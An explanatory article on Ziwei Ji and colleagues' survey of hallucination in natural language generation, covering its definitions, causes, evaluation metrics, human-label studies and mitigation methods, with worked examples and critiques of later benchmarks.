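# Ziwei Ji's survey of hallucination in language generation: metrics, mitigation methods and open problems

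## What the survey covers and how it defines hallucination

Natural language generation (NLG) is the branch of computing in which machines produce text, such as summaries, translations, replies in a conversation, answers to questions and prose descriptions of tables. Most NLG systems are now neural networks, and most of their output is fluent, but it does not always agree with the source material. A summary can contain a name that appears nowhere in the article, and a translation can have nothing to do with the original sentence. Language researchers call this fault hallucination, a word that computer vision researchers had earlier used for something desirable, such as adding plausible detail to a low-resolution image of a face.

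By the start of 2022, researchers in summarization, translation and dialogue had each developed their own ways to measure and reduce hallucination, and existing surveys covered one task at a time. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) set out to bring this work together in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. They classify the metrics and mitigation methods, review the main tasks one by one, and list the open problems.

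Ji and colleagues are concerned about hallucination because it hurts performance and raises safety risks. Their first safety examples are medical and hypothetical. An error in a summary of a patient's information form could harm the patient, and an error in translated instructions for a medicine could be life-threatening. Their privacy example comes from an experiment. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2020 that the right prompts can make a language model reproduce personal details from its training data, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Ji and colleagues count this as hallucination because the details are absent from the input. The details may still be correct, so the definition depends much more on the input than on truth.

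### Publication and versions

The survey first appeared as a preprint in February 2022. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2023) published it in *ACM Computing Surveys* (volume 55, issue 12, dated 3 March 2023). All ten authors were at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The journal article covers five tasks: abstractive summarization (summarizing in new words), dialogue, generative question answering, data-to-text generation and machine translation.

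The authors kept revising the preprint, and its versions differ in content. Later versions add a section on vision-language generation, which is generating text about images, such as captions. Version 6, from February 2024, also added a part on large language models (LLMs). Version 7, from July 2024, lacks that part, although the abstract on the preprint's web page still mentions it. The journal article covers neither topic, so anyone who cites the survey on image captioning or LLMs is citing a particular version of the preprint.

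### Source, reference and the two kinds of hallucination

In the survey, the source is the material that the output should be based on. Each source in a dataset comes with a reference, a human-written target text that the model learns to imitate and that evaluators often compare with the model's output. The authors define hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and they divide it into two types.

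The survey's example is a news article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the article. A summary that adds that China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic hallucination, because the article neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

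The survey defines faithfulness as agreement with the source and uses it as the opposite of hallucination. Factuality is agreement with facts about the world. A text can have either property without the other. If the article had given the wrong year for the Ebola vaccine, a faithful summary would have repeated the mistake, and a summary that corrected it would have counted as hallucinated.

The authors took this distinction from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, who also supply a good example of a true extrinsic hallucination. A BBC article describes how Zac Goldsmith became the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. It never gives the year of the election. The journalist's own one-sentence summary puts it in 2016, and so does the summary from a model built on GPT, an early general-purpose language model. The date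 is correct and useful to a reader, and by definition it is a hallucination. (The same machine summary calls the candidate "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist.)

Maynez and colleagues measured how often such additions are true. They collected five summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four by machine and one by a journalist, and had three trained annotators mark every unsupported stretch of text. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were erroneous. The systems were small by present standards, so the rates are of historical interest, but they explain why Ji and colleagues treat extrinsic hallucination with caution even though they accept that it can make a text more informative.

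Researchers disagreed about whether to allow true additions, as both Maynez and colleagues and Ji and colleagues acknowledge. Maynez and colleagues favoured allowing them if the summary is factual given the document and the relevant background knowledge. Ji and colleagues describe tolerance in summarization as very low, since the point of the task is to convey what the document contains. Tolerance is just as low in data-to-text generation but higher in open-ended chat, where users want an engaging partner as well as an accurate one. A reply that only restated the conversation would be poor, so a relevant fact from outside is welcome as long as it is not seriously wrong.

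What counts as the source also changes with the task, as the survey's examples of intrinsic hallucination show:

| Task | Source | Example of an intrinsic hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text generation | A table, database record or knowledge graph | The table gives a basketball team 18 wins and 5 losses; the text has "18-4" |
| Dialogue | The conversation so far, supplied knowledge, or both | The input specifies a moderate price range; the reply has a high one |
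| Generative question answering | Retrieved documents, or "world knowledge" | Wikipedia describes the Dow Jones as an index of 30 companies; the answer makes it an index of 30 indexes |
| Machine translation | The sentence in the original language | "Mike goes to the bookstore" becomes "Jerry doesn't go to the bookstore" |
| Image captioning (later preprints) | The image | The caption puts a mirror on a chest of drawers that has none |

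Translation researchers mostly define hallucination more narrowly than this table suggests. Many reserve the word for output that is completely disconnected from the original sentence and treat smaller departures as ordinary errors.

### Where the definitions strain

Ji and colleagues present their two categories as following earlier work, including that of Maynez and colleagues, but the two papers apply different tests. The survey's test is whether the source contradicts the output. Maynez and colleagues instead call a hallucination intrinsic if the model recombined material already in the document, and extrinsic if it added something new. One of their systems called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". They label this intrinsic because the model misused terms from the article, although they also note that the article does not settle whether Khan had held the office. By the survey's test,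 the same phrase would be extrinsic. Another system renamed the candidate Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith". Maynez and colleagues call that extrinsic because "Nigel" is not in the article, but the survey's test points to intrinsic because the article gives his name as Zac. The 90% error rate thus belongs to a category that only partly overlaps with the survey's.

The survey's definition of hallucination is hard to apply to question answering because it depends on a source, and a person who asks a question often supplies none. Ji and colleagues concede that the task has no standard definition of hallucination. They observe that work on it concentrates on intrinsic hallucination "where the source is the world knowledge", and they accept human ratings of factual correctness as a measure of faithfulness. Yet in the next subsection they distinguish faithfulness from factuality because they think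 it is clearer to keep source knowledge and world knowledge apart.

Treating everything known about the world as the source is inconsistent with the rest of the survey's classification, because a true statement could then never be a hallucination. Additions like the "2016" in the London summary would no longer count, and faithfulness and factuality would become the same property. Extrinsic hallucination would cover only claims that nobody can check. The survey's examples for the task go back to treating Wikipedia pages as the source. In one, a system defines a Sadducee as a person who acts deceitfully. The survey classes this as extrinsic because the retrieved pages can't be used to verify it. Measured against world knowledge, the answer is wrong (the Sadducees were a Jewish sect in antiquity) and the label would be intrinsic.

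This mattered less in 2022, when most of the systems under study worked from a document or table, than it did once people began asking LLMs questions directly. Researchers have since defined hallucination in different ways. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of how researchers use the term, lists some definitions that measure output against the supplied source and others that measure it against common knowledge. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts the phrase "plausible yet nonfactual content", which concerns factuality and doesn't mention a source. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) separates factual from faithfulness hallucinations and adds a third type for logical fallacies. Some later researchers have also given "extrinsic hallucination" a new meaning.

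### What the authors think causes it

The survey divides the causes of hallucination into those in the data and those in training and inference (when a finished model generates text), and it groups the remedies the same way.

Ji and colleagues attribute hallucination that comes from the data mainly to source-reference divergence, in which the reference contains information that the source lacks. This often happens when people take shortcuts to build a large dataset. WIKIBIO, a dataset for generating short biographies, pairs the infobox of a Wikipedia article (its table of key facts) with the article's first sentence, which nobody wrote to describe the infobox. For the musician Michael Dahlquist, the infobox gives his dates, his birthplace and the fact that he was a drummer, while the sentence adds that he played in the band Silkworm. Standard training rewards a model for matching the reference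 word by word, so here it rewards the model for producing a band name that it could not have got from the infobox.

According to the survey, 62% of the first sentences in WIKIBIO add information in this way. The figure comes from Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*. They had three crowd workers judge whether each sentence contained only what a reader could infer from its table. By majority vote, 38% of the sentences did. The workers' agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), partly because they differed over what one can reasonably infer, so the 62% is less certain than the survey suggests. Another result from the same study also suggests that the references add information. When workers chose between texts and were told to penalize any information not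 in the table, even if true, they preferred the output of the best neural system to the human-written references.

Some divergence is inherent to the task, and careful data collection would not remove it. In casual conversation, people bring up facts and opinions that nothing earlier in the exchange supports, and a model trained on their conversations will do the same. The survey also notes that when the same passage occurs many times in a training corpus, the model becomes biased towards repeating phrases from it.

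Clean data would not be enough to prevent hallucination, however. The authors cite Parikh and colleagues, who found that models hallucinate even when a dataset contains very little divergence, so they also look for causes in the models. Many of the systems they cover have an encoder, which converts the input into a numerical representation, and a decoder, which generates the output from it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An encoder that has learned false correlations represents the input badly. A decoder can draw on the wrong part of the input and mix up two similar entities. In an example elsewhere in the survey, a dialogue system merges Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal into "Roger Nadal".

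The way the decoder picks each token also matters. It can always take the most probable token, or choose at random among the *k* most probable, a method called top-*k* sampling that makes the text more varied. Dziri and colleagues found that this kind of sampling is associated with more hallucination. Ji and colleagues conjecture that the added randomness leads to unexpected and therefore unsupported content.

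Exposure bias is a mismatch between how a model is trained and how it is used. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens in the reference text. In use there is no reference, so it continues from its own output. If an early token is wrong, the model is continuing a text unlike those it was trained on, which makes further errors more likely, and the problem grows with the length of the output.

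The last cause on the list is memorized knowledge. A model first trained on a large general corpus, a step known as pretraining, retains much of it in its parameters. Longpre and colleagues found that such models can rely on what they have memorized over the input, which puts unsupported material into the output. Ji and colleagues do not estimate how much each cause contributes, and the evidence on this one is mixed. In the summarization study by Maynez and colleagues, the pretrained models were the most faithful to the article and the most factual, and a larger share of their extrinsic hallucinations was true. Pretraining seems to have helped those models interpret the article as well as leading them to add material from outside it.

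## How the survey classifies metrics, and how well they work

Ji and colleagues divide hallucination measures into automatic metrics and human evaluation. The automatic metrics are either statistical, which count the words two texts share, or model-based, which use neural networks to compare what the texts mean. Researchers developed both because the usual measures of text quality miss hallucination. The survey cites Falke and colleagues, who found hallucinated content in 25% of the summaries from systems that were state of the art by those usual measures.

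### Statistical metrics

ROUGE and BLEU, the standard measures for summaries and translations, count the n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that an output shares with a human-written reference. Neither uses the source, so if the reference contains details that the source doesn't support, an output scores higher for repeating them.

Using the source instead of the reference would not solve the problem, because one wrong word can make a sentence false. The article in the survey's Ebola example begins "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2019". Two possible summaries share these words with it:

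| Summary | Words also in the source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021" (false) | the, first, Ebola, vaccine, was, approved, in | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| "Ebola vaccine okayed by regulators in 2019" (true) | Ebola, vaccine, by, in, 2019 | 5 of 7 (71%) |

The false summary scores higher. Counting pairs of adjacent words doesn't help either, since the false summary shares 2 of its 7 pairs with the source and the true one shares only 1 of its 6.

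Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT, a metric that checks text generated from a table against both the table and the reference, because references often add information that isn't in the table. For precision, an n-gram in the output counts as correct if it appears in the reference or if the table supports it. For recall, PARENT counts only the reference n-grams that the table supports, and it also measures how much of the table the output covers. According to *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), another survey, the precision rule rewards correct information that the reference left out, and the recall rule ignores incorrect information that the reference added.

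The precision rule still misses some hallucinations. In the WIKIBIO example, a system loses nothing on recall for leaving out Michael Dahlquist's band, but it gets credit if it supplies the name from memory, because the word is in the reference. PARENT-T, a variant from *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (2020), avoids this by ignoring the reference and scoring each n-gram by the fraction of its words that occur anywhere in the table. But if a table gives the Houston Rockets a record of 18-5 and the Denver Nuggets 10-13, a text that swaps the two records still gets full marks for precision, since every number is in the table.

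Knowledge F1 applies the same idea to dialogue. It combines precision, the share of the reply's individual words that also appear in the supplied knowledge, with recall, the share of the knowledge's words that also appear in the reply. If the opening of the Ebola article is used as the knowledge and every word is counted, the false summary scores 0.70 and the true one 0.53.

### Model-based metrics

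Metrics based on information extraction reduce each text to triples of subject, relation and object, then compare them. The source yields (first Ebola vaccine, approved in, 2019) and the false summary yields (first Ebola vaccine, approved in, 2021), so the years don't match. This method ignores words that carry no checkable information, but its accuracy depends on the extraction model. If the model fails to treat "okayed" and "approved" as the same relation, the metric will find no match for the true paraphrase.

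In question-answering metrics, one model generates questions and answers from the output, such as "When was the first Ebola vaccine approved?" with the answer "2021". A second model answers the same questions from the source and gets "2019". The metric then scores how similar the two sets of answers are. An error by either model affects the score.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. An NLI metric gives the source and the output to a model trained for this task and uses the probability of entailment as the score. In the Ebola example, the source entails the true paraphrase, contradicts the 2021 date and is neutral towards the claim about Chinese vaccine trials. The contradiction label corresponds to intrinsic hallucination and the neutral label to extrinsic hallucination.

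Falke and colleagues found that ready-made NLI models transfer poorly to summarization. One reason is that these models mostly learn from pairs of short texts, whereas a source can be a whole article. Laban and colleagues addressed this with SummaC, a metric that applies an NLI model sentence by sentence. Another limitation, which Goyal and Durrett pointed out, is that a verdict on a whole sentence doesn't show which part is wrong.

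Metrics still agree only weakly with human judgment on text from recent models. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared three NLI scores with human ratings of clinical-trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best of the three had a correlation of only 0.30 with the faithfulness ratings. Because the sample had just 51 annotated pairs, the true correlation could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.5. The correlation was weakest for unsupported claims, which roughly correspond to extrinsic hallucination.

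Ji and colleagues argue that NLI labels and faithfulness are not equivalent, so researchers need purpose-built data. Their example pairs the premise "Putin is president" with the output "Putin is U.S. president". They say that one could label this pair neutral or entailed, although "U.S." is unsupported. The example does not establish their point. Someone can be president of another country, so the premise doesn't entail the output, although the output entails the premise. The correct label is neutral, and the survey calls a neutral output an extrinsic hallucination. A model that chose "entailed" would have made an NLI error.

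Their conclusion is still right, and dialogue provides a better argument for it. A reply such as "That sounds fun!" is neutral towards almost any source, but it makes no factual claim that would need support.

Researchers train faithfulness classifiers on data built for the purpose. Some create it automatically by inserting errors into correct text, for example by changing 2019 to 2021 and marking the new date as hallucinated. Others have people annotate real model outputs. Santhanam et al. and Honovich et al. did this with replies based on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations grounded in Wikipedia passages. A classifier may learn to recognize the kinds of errors in its training data but miss others.

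The last model-based method compares two language models. In *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020), both have the same architecture and are trained to produce the same references, but only one is also given the source. If a table gives a person's birth month, the model with the source should give that month a high probability, while the other should spread its probability over all twelve. The metric flags a token as hallucinated when the model without the source gives it a higher probability than the model with the source does.

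Suppose the next token in a summary of the Ebola article is "2021". The model with the source, which contains "2019", might give "2021" a probability of 1%, while the model without the source might give it 5% because it is a plausible recent year. The second model has the lower loss (the negative logarithm of the probability, 3.0 against 4.6), so the metric flags the token. The overall score is the share of tokens flagged. The metric works only if the model with the source is itself faithful, but that model is trained on the same references, including those that add unsupported details.

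### Human evaluation

Because the automatic metrics were imperfect, human evaluation was still one of the most common approaches when Ji and colleagues wrote their survey. Annotators score each output on a scale, or compare it with the reference or another system's output. A comparison shows which text is better, but not whether either is free of hallucination.

Researchers use inconsistent names for their rating scales. Ji and colleagues found studies that asked annotators about faithfulness, factual consistency, fidelity, factualness, factuality, hallucination and "fact contradicting", all to judge whether an output agrees with its source. The studies that rated "factuality" used the source as the standard of fact, so they measured what the survey calls faithfulness. Other scales, such as correctness and informativeness, also penalize missing information. Readers therefore can't tell from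 the names of the scales alone whether two studies measured the same property.

### Metrics added for large language models

Version 6 of the preprint divides metrics for LLMs into reference-dependent and reference-free ones. Here, "reference" means a trusted outside text, such as a Wikipedia article, rather than the human-written target in a dataset.

FActScore is a reference-dependent metric for long answers. It splits a response into short claims of one fact each, checks each claim against Wikipedia, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. The survey's false Ebola summary makes three claims: a first Ebola vaccine won approval, the approval came in 2021, and China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. The first and third are true, so the score would be two thirds. If the claims were checked against the source article alone, only the first would be supported, and the score would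 be one third. FActScore therefore measures factuality, whereas most of the survey's earlier metrics are meant to measure faithfulness.

The result also depends on how the text is split. If the approval and its date formed one claim, the score against Wikipedia would be one half. A model can also raise its score by writing less. LongWiki, part of a 2025 benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues, counters this by adding a form of recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a fixed quota. With a quota of 32, an answer whose eight claims are all supported has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, which gives a combined score of 0.40.

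An LLM judge can do the checking in such a metric, or it can assess the output as a whole. In *HalluScan* (2026), the judge splits an answer into claims and decides whether each has support, and the hallucination score is the share of claims without it. The judge is prompted to use both the supplied context and general knowledge, which mixes faithfulness with factuality. A true claim could therefore count as supported even if it is absent from the source.

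### Tests against human labels

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested six sets of metrics on four datasets and 37 language models. They compared the metrics with human labels on only five existing collections of answers, and used the 37 models for other tests, such as whether scores improve with model size. Three of the collections contain dialogue replies from a benchmark called Begin. The other two, one of dialogue and one of question answering, come from HaluEval, which contains correct answers and hallucinated ones that ChatGPT produced.

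| Metric | Type | Average agreement, as published | Average weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | LLM judge | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | Combination of the other five | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Q² | Question answering | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Critic | NLI-based classifier | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Knowledge-BertScore | Similarity of meaning to the source | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| UniEval consistency | Trained evaluator | 0.50 | 0.54 |

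The published averages mix two measures. Metrics with a yes-or-no output are scored by weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for both labels, and the others by the area under a precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores between 0.50 and 0.56. The last column uses weighted F1 for every metric. The LLM judge ranks first either way, but Q² drops from third on the published averages to fifth on weighted F1, so the order of the middle group means little.

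Critic's average hides a large difference between datasets. It scored 0.83, its best result, on the Begin replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, but only 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogue, which is no better than chance. Both datasets are dialogue, so a change of task can't explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that the Begin replies resemble data Critic's developers had worked with, since the same team made FaithDial, a dataset of corrected Wizard of Wikipedia replies.

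A metric can also score well without distinguishing hallucinated replies from faithful ones. UniEval's consistency score labelled 2,949 of 2,950 replies in one Begin collection as hallucinated, yet it reached a weighted F1 of 0.75 because most of them were. Kulkarni and colleagues also left out replies that Begin's annotators had marked as "generic", so the test avoids small talk, which is hard to label with NLI categories.

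*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) looked at short answers to factual questions. Three annotators labelled 200 answers by Mistral-7B, a small open model, and the researchers compared these labels with the results from ROUGE and an LLM judge, again GPT-4o mini. Under ROUGE, an answer counted as wrong if its overlap with the correct answer was below 0.3. The reported agreement with the annotators was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE.

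The researchers chose the sample to study cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these figures do not describe performance on ordinary answers. Each method caught 95.7% of the wrong answers, so they must have agreed on most of those. The 200 answers therefore can't all be disagreements, although the appendix gives that impression. The published precision and recall fit a sample with 70 wrong answers, where each method caught 67 but the judge also flagged 24 correct answers and ROUGE flagged 100. On those counts, the judge matched the annotators on 86.5% of the answers and ROUGE on 48.5%. The published agreement figures are instead Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

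ROUGE's main fault in this setting is that it rejects correct answers for being long. When the expected answer is "1813", a full sentence saying that Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* appeared in 1813 scores about 0.15 and fails. A wrong answer can also pass, as when "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the correct "24 episodes".

Part of the problem is the fixed cutoff. The researchers also compared several metrics with the judge's labels on three full datasets using AUROC, which needs no cutoff. AUROC is the probability that a metric ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as worse than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. When the models answered without worked examples, ROUGE's AUROC was 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, higher than that of BLEU, BERTScore, UniEval and the NLI-based SummaC. ROUGE may therefore be a reasonable way to rank short answers, even though a cutoff of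 0.3 labels them badly.

The judge had an easier task than most LLM judges are given, because its prompt included the correct answer. Checking a summary against a long document is harder, and so is recognizing a valid inference. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found that when judges rated interpretations of what people had said, they marked down inferences that people accepted, because the speaker had not stated them explicitly. The judges also gave top marks to responses that echoed the original wording but interpreted little.

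Human labels are also open to dispute. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check two older collections of human-labelled news summaries. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases in which the models and the label did not all agree. Where both models' answers differed from the human label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one collection and 55 of 63 in the other. The reviewers had seen the models' explanations, which may have swayed them, and they initially disagreed with each other in 12% to 17% of cases.

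The original labels in the two collections also follow different rules. The first collection used a majority vote for each sentence. Under the second's stricter rule, a summary counted as hallucinated if any one of three experts gave it less than full marks for consistency. The same expert opinions could therefore produce different labels.

### Detection without a reference

Reference-free metrics are based on signs that a model is unsure. Uncertainty-based methods combine the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens into one number, such as their average or minimum. Consistency-based methods ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If it dates the Ebola approval to 2019, 2021 and 2020 in turn, at least two of the answers are wrong. If it answers 2021 every time, the method detects no error, even if 2021 is wrong. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in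 *Large Language Models Hallucination* that uncertainty-based methods have the same weakness and often miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

Version 6 of the survey calls consistency the more reliable of the two approaches. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) found that this depends on the task. It tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On question answering, perplexity, computed from the token probabilities of a single answer, matched or beat every method based on repeated samples for all four models. On summarization, an NLI comparison of repeated samples matched perplexity for one model and beat it for the other three. Asking a model to state its confidence was generally less useful than comparing samples.

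Every type of detector performed close to chance on summarization, with average AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.61. Some detectors that use a model's internal activations did much better on other tasks, scoring as high as 0.93 on tool use, but they require access to the model and often labelled training data. GPT-4o mini supplied the labels for the whole benchmark, so the scores measure agreement with an LLM judge, not with people.

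In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 measures of uncertainty on three small models and four datasets. They used human labels for one dataset, RAGTruth, in which models answer from supplied documents. The measures gave a useful signal when a model answered short questions from memory, but most were close to chance on RAGTruth. Training can make a model confident in a statement that the supplied document does not support.

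A measure that did well on one dataset often did badly on another. With the model held fixed, the measures' rankings on different datasets had a correlation of only about 0.1. For the largest model, Llama 2 13B, answer length was the best predictor of hallucination on RAGTruth, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.69 for the best uncertainty measure. People found hallucinations in 27% of the shortest fifth of that model's answers and 85% of the longest fifth, partly because a longer answer has more opportunities for error.

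## How the survey classifies methods for reducing hallucination

Ji and colleagues group methods for reducing hallucination by the cause they address. Data-related methods change the text a model learns from or the information it receives with a request. Modeling and inference methods change the network, its training or the way it produces text. The survey classes supplying a model with retrieved documents as data-related, although this usually happens while the model is in use. Modeling and inference methods also include correcting a finished text, which leaves the model that wrote it unchanged.

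The survey seldom gives figures for how much a method helped. It is more informative about how the methods work and what they cost.

### Data-related methods

The most direct remedy for references that add unsupported details is to have people write new ones. But references written from scratch may lack diversity, so some researchers asked annotators to revise existing sentences instead. The annotators deleted phrases the source didn't support, then removed anything that depended on the surrounding text, and finally fixed the grammar.

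Suppose the reference for Michael Dahlquist's infobox were "He was also the drummer in the band Silkworm". The first step removes "in the band Silkworm", since the band isn't in the infobox. The second replaces "He" with the name and drops "also", since both words refer back to an earlier sentence. That leaves "Michael Dahlquist was the drummer", and the third step changes "the" to "a". Parikh and colleagues had annotators rewrite sentences from the web in this way.

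Other researchers clean existing datasets automatically. They score every source-reference pair with a hallucination metric, rank the pairs and discard the worst. Ji and colleagues consider this suitable for data with low or moderate noise. In WIKIBIO, where such noise is common, a strict filter would discard most of the dataset. It would also discard accurate text, because the unsupported part of a reference may be only a few words. Dahlquist's reference correctly describes him as a drummer, and a model could learn from that part.

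Zhou and colleagues avoided this waste in machine translation by keeping each reference but ignoring the training loss on any token that a detector had labelled as hallucinated, so the model did not learn to produce it. Translation quality improved as measured by BLEU, and hallucination fell substantially.

Researchers can also correct the source to match the reference. A model extracts attribute-value pairs from the reference, such as (band, Silkworm), and a matching step uses them to correct the source table. This keeps every example, but it works mainly for data-to-text generation, because a table is easier to correct than free text. It also copies any errors in the reference into the source.

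The last data-related method adds information to the input, such as a list of facts extracted from the source itself or documents from outside. Shuster and colleagues (2021) applied retrieval augmentation to dialogue. Their system searches for relevant passages and bases its reply on both those passages and the conversation. In the survey's terms, the retrieved passages become part of the source, so a true statement that would have been an extrinsic hallucination given the conversation alone is faithful if a passage supports it. However, the added material may not fit the original input. A knowledge graph, for example, has a different form from a sentence, and the model has to learn how the two correspond.

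### Modeling and inference methods

Changes to the encoder are meant to give the model a better representation of the source. Zhu and colleagues added a graph network that encodes facts extracted from an article, so the model receives links such as (first Ebola vaccine, approved in, 2019) and doesn't have to infer them from the prose.

Aralikatte and colleagues worked on attention, the mechanism that gives some parts of the source more weight than others. They added a bias towards words related to the source document, which made summaries of BBC articles more faithful. This bias should make "Nigel Goldsmith" less likely when the article mentions only Zac, but it can't stop a model from swapping two basketball teams' records, because both records are in the source.

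One change to the decoder makes sampling less random as a sentence goes on, because random choices near the end of a sentence are especially likely to cause hallucination. Ji and colleagues warn that decoders designed for faithfulness may produce less fluent or less varied text.

The survey lists planning among the training methods. With planning, the system selects what to mention, and in what order, before it writes. If planning is a separate first step, a mistake in the plan carries over into the text and can lead to further mistakes. Planning also makes the output less diverse.

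In reinforcement learning, the model generates a whole text, receives a score called a reward, and learns to make high-scoring texts more likely. Because the model trains on its own output, this also addresses exposure bias. Mesgar and colleagues used it for chatbots with an assigned persona. An NLI model compares each reply with the persona, so a chatbot described as having two dogs gets a low reward for saying that it has never owned a pet. Training is hard and slow to converge because the number of possible texts is enormous.

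Multi-task learning trains one model on the main task and a related one. Garg and colleagues also trained a translation model on word alignment, which means identifying the source word that each output word corresponds to. This keeps the translation closer to the original sentence. Researchers still have to choose a helpful second task, and training on both at once is harder to optimize.

Control codes let an operator adjust how much a model hallucinates. During training, each reference text has a code for how much unsupported content it contains. When the model generates text, the operator supplies the code for "little". The method may need annotated data, but it keeps the noisy examples and allows different settings for a chatbot and a summarizer.

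Post-processing corrects a model's output without changing the model. Cao and colleagues (2020) altered correct reference summaries by rule and trained a corrector to restore the originals. For the Ebola article, the corrector might learn to change "2021" back to "2019". This approach needs little training data and works with any summarizer, including one chosen for its fluency. But the corrector may miss errors unlike those it was trained on, and Ji and colleagues add that corrections tend to make the text ungrammatical.

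A correction can also change too much. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reports results for two editors that revised the same drafts using the same retrieved evidence. EFEC, which learned from examples, raised the share of content that human judges could attribute to the evidence by 12.9 percentage points on one set of 150 passages, but it preserved the original intent in only 16% of them. RARR, which prompts a language model to find and revise unsupported claims, raised attribution by only 8.0 points but preserved the intent in 90%. A ranking based on attribution alone would put EFEC first, even though it usually changed what the draft was meant to convey.

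### Using one metric to train and to grade

Ji and colleagues point out that some reinforcement learning rewards are based on the metrics that researchers use for evaluation. Evaluating the finished system with the same metric is circular, because a higher score shows that training worked as intended but not that the output is more faithful.

Knowledge F1 scored the false Ebola summary above the true one, so a system trained to maximize it would get a higher reward for the false summary. If the system then produced the false summary instead of the true one, its score on a test using the same metric would rise. The system could also get a perfect score by copying the source word for word.

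Automatic data cleaning has the same problem as reinforcement learning. It uses hallucination metrics to decide which training examples to keep, so a model trained on those examples is indirectly optimized to do well on the same metrics. Using a different metric for the final test helps, but two NLI models trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes. Human labels are a better check, though they have the limitations described in the previous section.

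### The same two branches for large language models

Version 6 of the preprint applies the classification to LLMs. Among data methods, it first covers pretraining, where the developers of Llama 2 increased the share of the most factual sources in their corpus. Smaller datasets for later training are easier to check by hand. For GPT-4, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as non-factual and used them to train a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning. To reduce hallucination about supplied text, OpenAI used training examples that GPT-4 had generated.

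Retrieval augmentation stays in the data branch. Version 6 cites Zhang and colleagues, who argue that it doesn't reduce hallucination consistently, because a user's question may not match the way the knowledge base organizes its information. The model may then draw a false connection or rely on its memory rather than the retrieved text. Their system, MixAlign, rewrites the question to fit the knowledge base and asks the user for clarification if the match is still uncertain.

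The survey's two branches, data-related methods and modeling and inference methods, overlap more for LLMs than for earlier systems. Version 6 lists CRITIC, which checks a draft with tools such as a search engine and revises it, as a data-related method. It lists PURR under modeling and inference, although PURR also searches for evidence about a draft and corrects it, using a specially trained editor.

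The modeling branch includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of outputs determine the reward. The survey's example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further. On tasks where the answer should rest on supplied text, such as summarization, GPT-3 had a hallucination rate of 41% and InstructGPT had a rate of 21%. These rates measure unfaithfulness to the supplied text, not factual error in general. OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on human demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

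Inference-time intervention changes a model's internal activations while it writes. Its developers had found that a simple classifier using a model's activations could tell true from false about 40 percentage points more often than the model answered correctly. So they looked for attention heads (small components of the network) whose activations distinguish true statements from false ones. The method shifts those activations in the direction associated with truth as the model generates each token. It raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions.

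Another experiment in the same study had a smaller effect. According to Huang, it raised the share of LLaMA-7B's answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%. The intervention also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising cross-entropy (the average loss per token) from 2.16 to 2.41.

Decoding by contrasting layers, or DoLa, compares the next-token predictions from the last layer of a network with those from an earlier layer. It favours tokens that become more probable between the two, on the theory that later layers add factual knowledge. Ji and colleagues report that DoLa consistently improves truthfulness. The figures that Huang reproduces for LLaMA-33B show something else:

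| Answers to TruthfulQA, LLaMA-33B | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True | 62.5% | 56.4% |
| Informative | 69.0% | 92.4% |
| Both true and informative | 31.7% | 49.1% |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. An evasive answer counts as true but uninformative. With DoLa, the model evaded fewer questions and gave more useful answers but also more false ones, so whether it hallucinated less depends on which measure one uses.

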